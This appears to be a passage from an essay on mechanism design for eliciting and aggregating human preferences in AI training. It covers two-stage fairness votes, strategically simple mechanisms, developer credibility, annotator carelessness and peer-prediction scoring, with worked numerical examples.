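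The method also suits a median vote on $p$, the number that runs from 1 for the average down to $-\infty$ for maximin. Suppose B reports 0.2 and C reports −1. The developer could tell A: "The other reports allow any result from −1 to 0.2. You will get the value in that range closest to the one you report." If A prefers values closer to its favourite, it can easily see that it should report its favourite. The argument works even if the developer doesn't reveal the two numbers.

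This should work better than just telling people to be honest, which the Israeli organisers had already done. Applicants who said they had read the FAQ were less likely to rank a funded place below an unfunded one. But careful applicants may be more likely both to read the FAQ and to fill in the form correctly.

However, presenting a manipulable rule as a menu doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Under maximin without charges, A can change its own menu by misreporting its utilities, so no truthful description could persuade A that honesty is best.

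### Easy stages and difficult strategies

The ascending and sealed-bid auctions present bidders with the same decision in different ways. If everyone plays their best strategy, the same person wins at the same price. A two-stage design, in contrast, also limits which results are possible. A developer who only wants easy steps can avoid that limit by asking about fairness on one screen and preferences on the next, then using all the answers together in a joint mechanism.

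The stage-one question may also be easy to answer but hard to answer strategically. It can be as short as "Should the model serve the largest total or the worst-off group?" But to find out which answer benefits it, A has to predict everyone's stage-two reports, the policy each criterion would select and any charges.

Börgers and Li (a different Li), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), offer a way to analyse this difficulty. They call a mechanism strategically simple if participants can find a best strategy by considering only their own preferences and what the others might want, assuming the others won't choose strategies that are clearly bad for them. Participants don't need to guess what others believe about them.

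Suppose a seller owns an item worth £4 to her, and the designer sets a maximum price of £10. The seller may lower the price, and the buyer then accepts or refuses. The buyer's choice is trivial. If the seller thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £10, a price $q$ gives her an expected gain of

$$(q - 4)\,\frac{10 - q}{10}$$

which is highest at £7. This mechanism is strategically simple. If the buyer and seller had to name prices at the same time, the seller would want to ask for slightly less than the buyer's offer. The buyer's offer would depend on what the buyer expected the seller to ask, which would depend on what the seller expected the buyer to offer, and so on.

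One family of strategically simple mechanisms looks a lot like a two-stage design. One participant chooses from a list of strategyproof rules, and the others then report under the chosen rule. For example, C might choose two of the three policies, and A and B would then vote between them, with a fixed rule for ties. C only has to know that A and B both rank the policies in the order X, Y, Z. If C leaves out X, A and B choose Y, and C gets 5 instead of the 1 it would get from X.

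A two-stage design would belong to this family if a single council chose between weighted sums and the developer then used charges. If many people vote on the criterion, the design may no longer be simple. Börgers and Li describe three people who take turns removing one of four options. Each person faces an easy question, but the second has to consider how the first person's beliefs relate to the third person's preferences, and the first has to consider how the second will reason about this. If A, B and C choose the criterion by majority vote, A's vote matters only if B and C disagree. That disagreement may be evidence about their utilities, and so about which policy each criterion would select.

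In settings like voting, where people may have any preferences over the options, Börgers and Li prove that no strategically simple mechanism always chooses the policy with the highest total utility. They expect that a designer could persuasively explain the best strategy to participants who wouldn't find it themselves, but they leave experiments to future research.

Uncertainty about the consequences of stage one may act as a partial veil of ignorance, but some participants will be less uncertain than others. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that students with lower scores on a reasoning test misreported more often, even in a system meant to remove the advantage of being clever. If a company or advocacy group can hire an analyst to predict stage two and ordinary users can't, an easy ballot will produce honest reports mainly from the ordinary users.

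No experiment seems to have compared the two designs directly. A useful one would assign people known utilities and compare three groups: one using a joint mechanism all at once, one using the same mechanism step by step, and one using a true two-stage design. If the second group reported their utilities as accurately as the third, the benefit of the two-stage design would come from presenting the task in steps.

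### Checking, correcting and reusing the result

People also have to trust the developer. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes Akbarpour and Li's standard, under which a mechanism is credible if the organiser can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that participants wouldn't notice. VCG isn't credible when its charges are based on private reports. In the running example, A normally pays 4 and the others pay nothing. Suppose the developer invents a fourth group that values Z at 5 and the other policies at 0. X still wins, but A now pays 9 and B pays 3. Neither group can detect the fraud without seeing all the reports.

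A publicly stated criterion makes some checks easier. Anyone can count the stage-one votes if the developer publishes them, and can confirm that Y has the highest minimum utility if it also publishes the utilities. Users who object can say whether they dispute the criterion or the estimate of what they want. An auditor with all the reports could also rerun a joint mechanism, but few users could check the calculation themselves. Publishing the rule would not reveal that the developer had invented a participant in either design.

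Separating the stages can also limit the effect of errors. In the joint mechanism sketched earlier, with each group placing 5 points on having its preferred criterion used, maximin beats the sum by 25 to 24 and the developer trains Y. If the developer overestimates the value of X to A by 2 points, the sum wins by 26 to 25 and the developer trains X instead. In a two-stage design that had already chosen maximin, the same error would not change the result, because A would still value Y at 5. An error in A's utility for Y could still matter, but the developer would know which stage to correct.

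A developer can also save money by reusing the criterion for later models and repeating only stage two, as long as the utility scale stays the same. But participants may get better at manipulating stage two with each repetition, because they learn how the criterion works in practice.

The disadvantages are that the developer has to organise another round of questions, and that those questions are abstract. In Layard and Oparina's British survey, people who found the question fairly clear gave answers that implied a $p$ about 0.2 lower than the whole sample's. Confusion may therefore have affected the result, although these people may also have differed in other ways. Ordinary people can apparently answer questions about welfare, but their answers depend on the wording, as they did in the veil-of-ignorance experiments. Questions about concrete trade-offs, like those in the food-donation study,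 may be easier to answer.

### Careless answers

All of this assumes that people try to answer well. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, treats effort and honesty as separate choices an annotator makes. Someone paid for each comparison may click without reading, with no wish to influence the model.

Carelessness can still change whose preferences count. Suppose a group prefers one response by 3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its members choose that response 95% of the time. If they click at random on a fifth of the pairs, they choose it only 86% of the time. The fitted gap then falls to about 1.8 points, and under the sum criterion the group loses almost two-fifths of its influence on that choice. If every group were equally careless, they would all lose similar amounts of influence. Carelessness is more dangerous when one group gets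 bored sooner than another, perhaps because the questions are in its second language.

Researchers in a field called peer prediction try to reward effort by comparing people's answers. A simple version pays each annotator according to

$$\text{agreement on the same pair} - \text{agreement on different pairs}$$

Suppose two attentive annotators with similar tastes agree on 80% of the pairs they both label, while their answers to unrelated pairs match 50% of the time. Each scores the difference, 0.3. If both always choose the first response, they agree on everything, including unrelated pairs, and score 0. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this scoring method to answers with more than two options, and guarantees that honest effort scores higher than any strategy in which annotators answer without forming a view.

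This method works less well when people disagree. If C's tastes are the opposite of A's, they might agree on only 20% of shared pairs, which gives C a score of −0.3. C could raise it to 0.3 by answering as A would. Across opposing groups, this simple version would therefore reward the minority for hiding its preferences. Comparing people only with others who share their tastes would avoid this, but the developer would first need honest answers to sort people into groups.

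A higher average reward for honesty may not be enough either. An annotator who must score above a threshold to keep the job cares about the chance of reaching it. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore want honesty to give the best chance of passing, whatever the threshold. They find that no existing method achieves this without strong assumptions, and propose one that does for labels with two options. Manyika and colleagues propose a different method, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but have not yet proved that it has the properties they want.

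No study seems to have tested whether carelessness or strategic misreporting does more damage in AI training. Wojtowicz and colleagues remark that strategic misreporting isn't yet a major problem for chatbots, which suggests that carelessness matters more for now, at least among paid annotators. Stage one may be especially vulnerable to carelessness, because a voter with almost no chance of deciding the criterion has little reason either to lie or to think hard about an abstract question. Peer prediction can't help much there, because two people can think carefully about fairness and disagree. A developer could instead ask each person about the same trade-off twice, with the groups in a different order. Someone who gave different answers probably wasn't paying attention or had no settled view.
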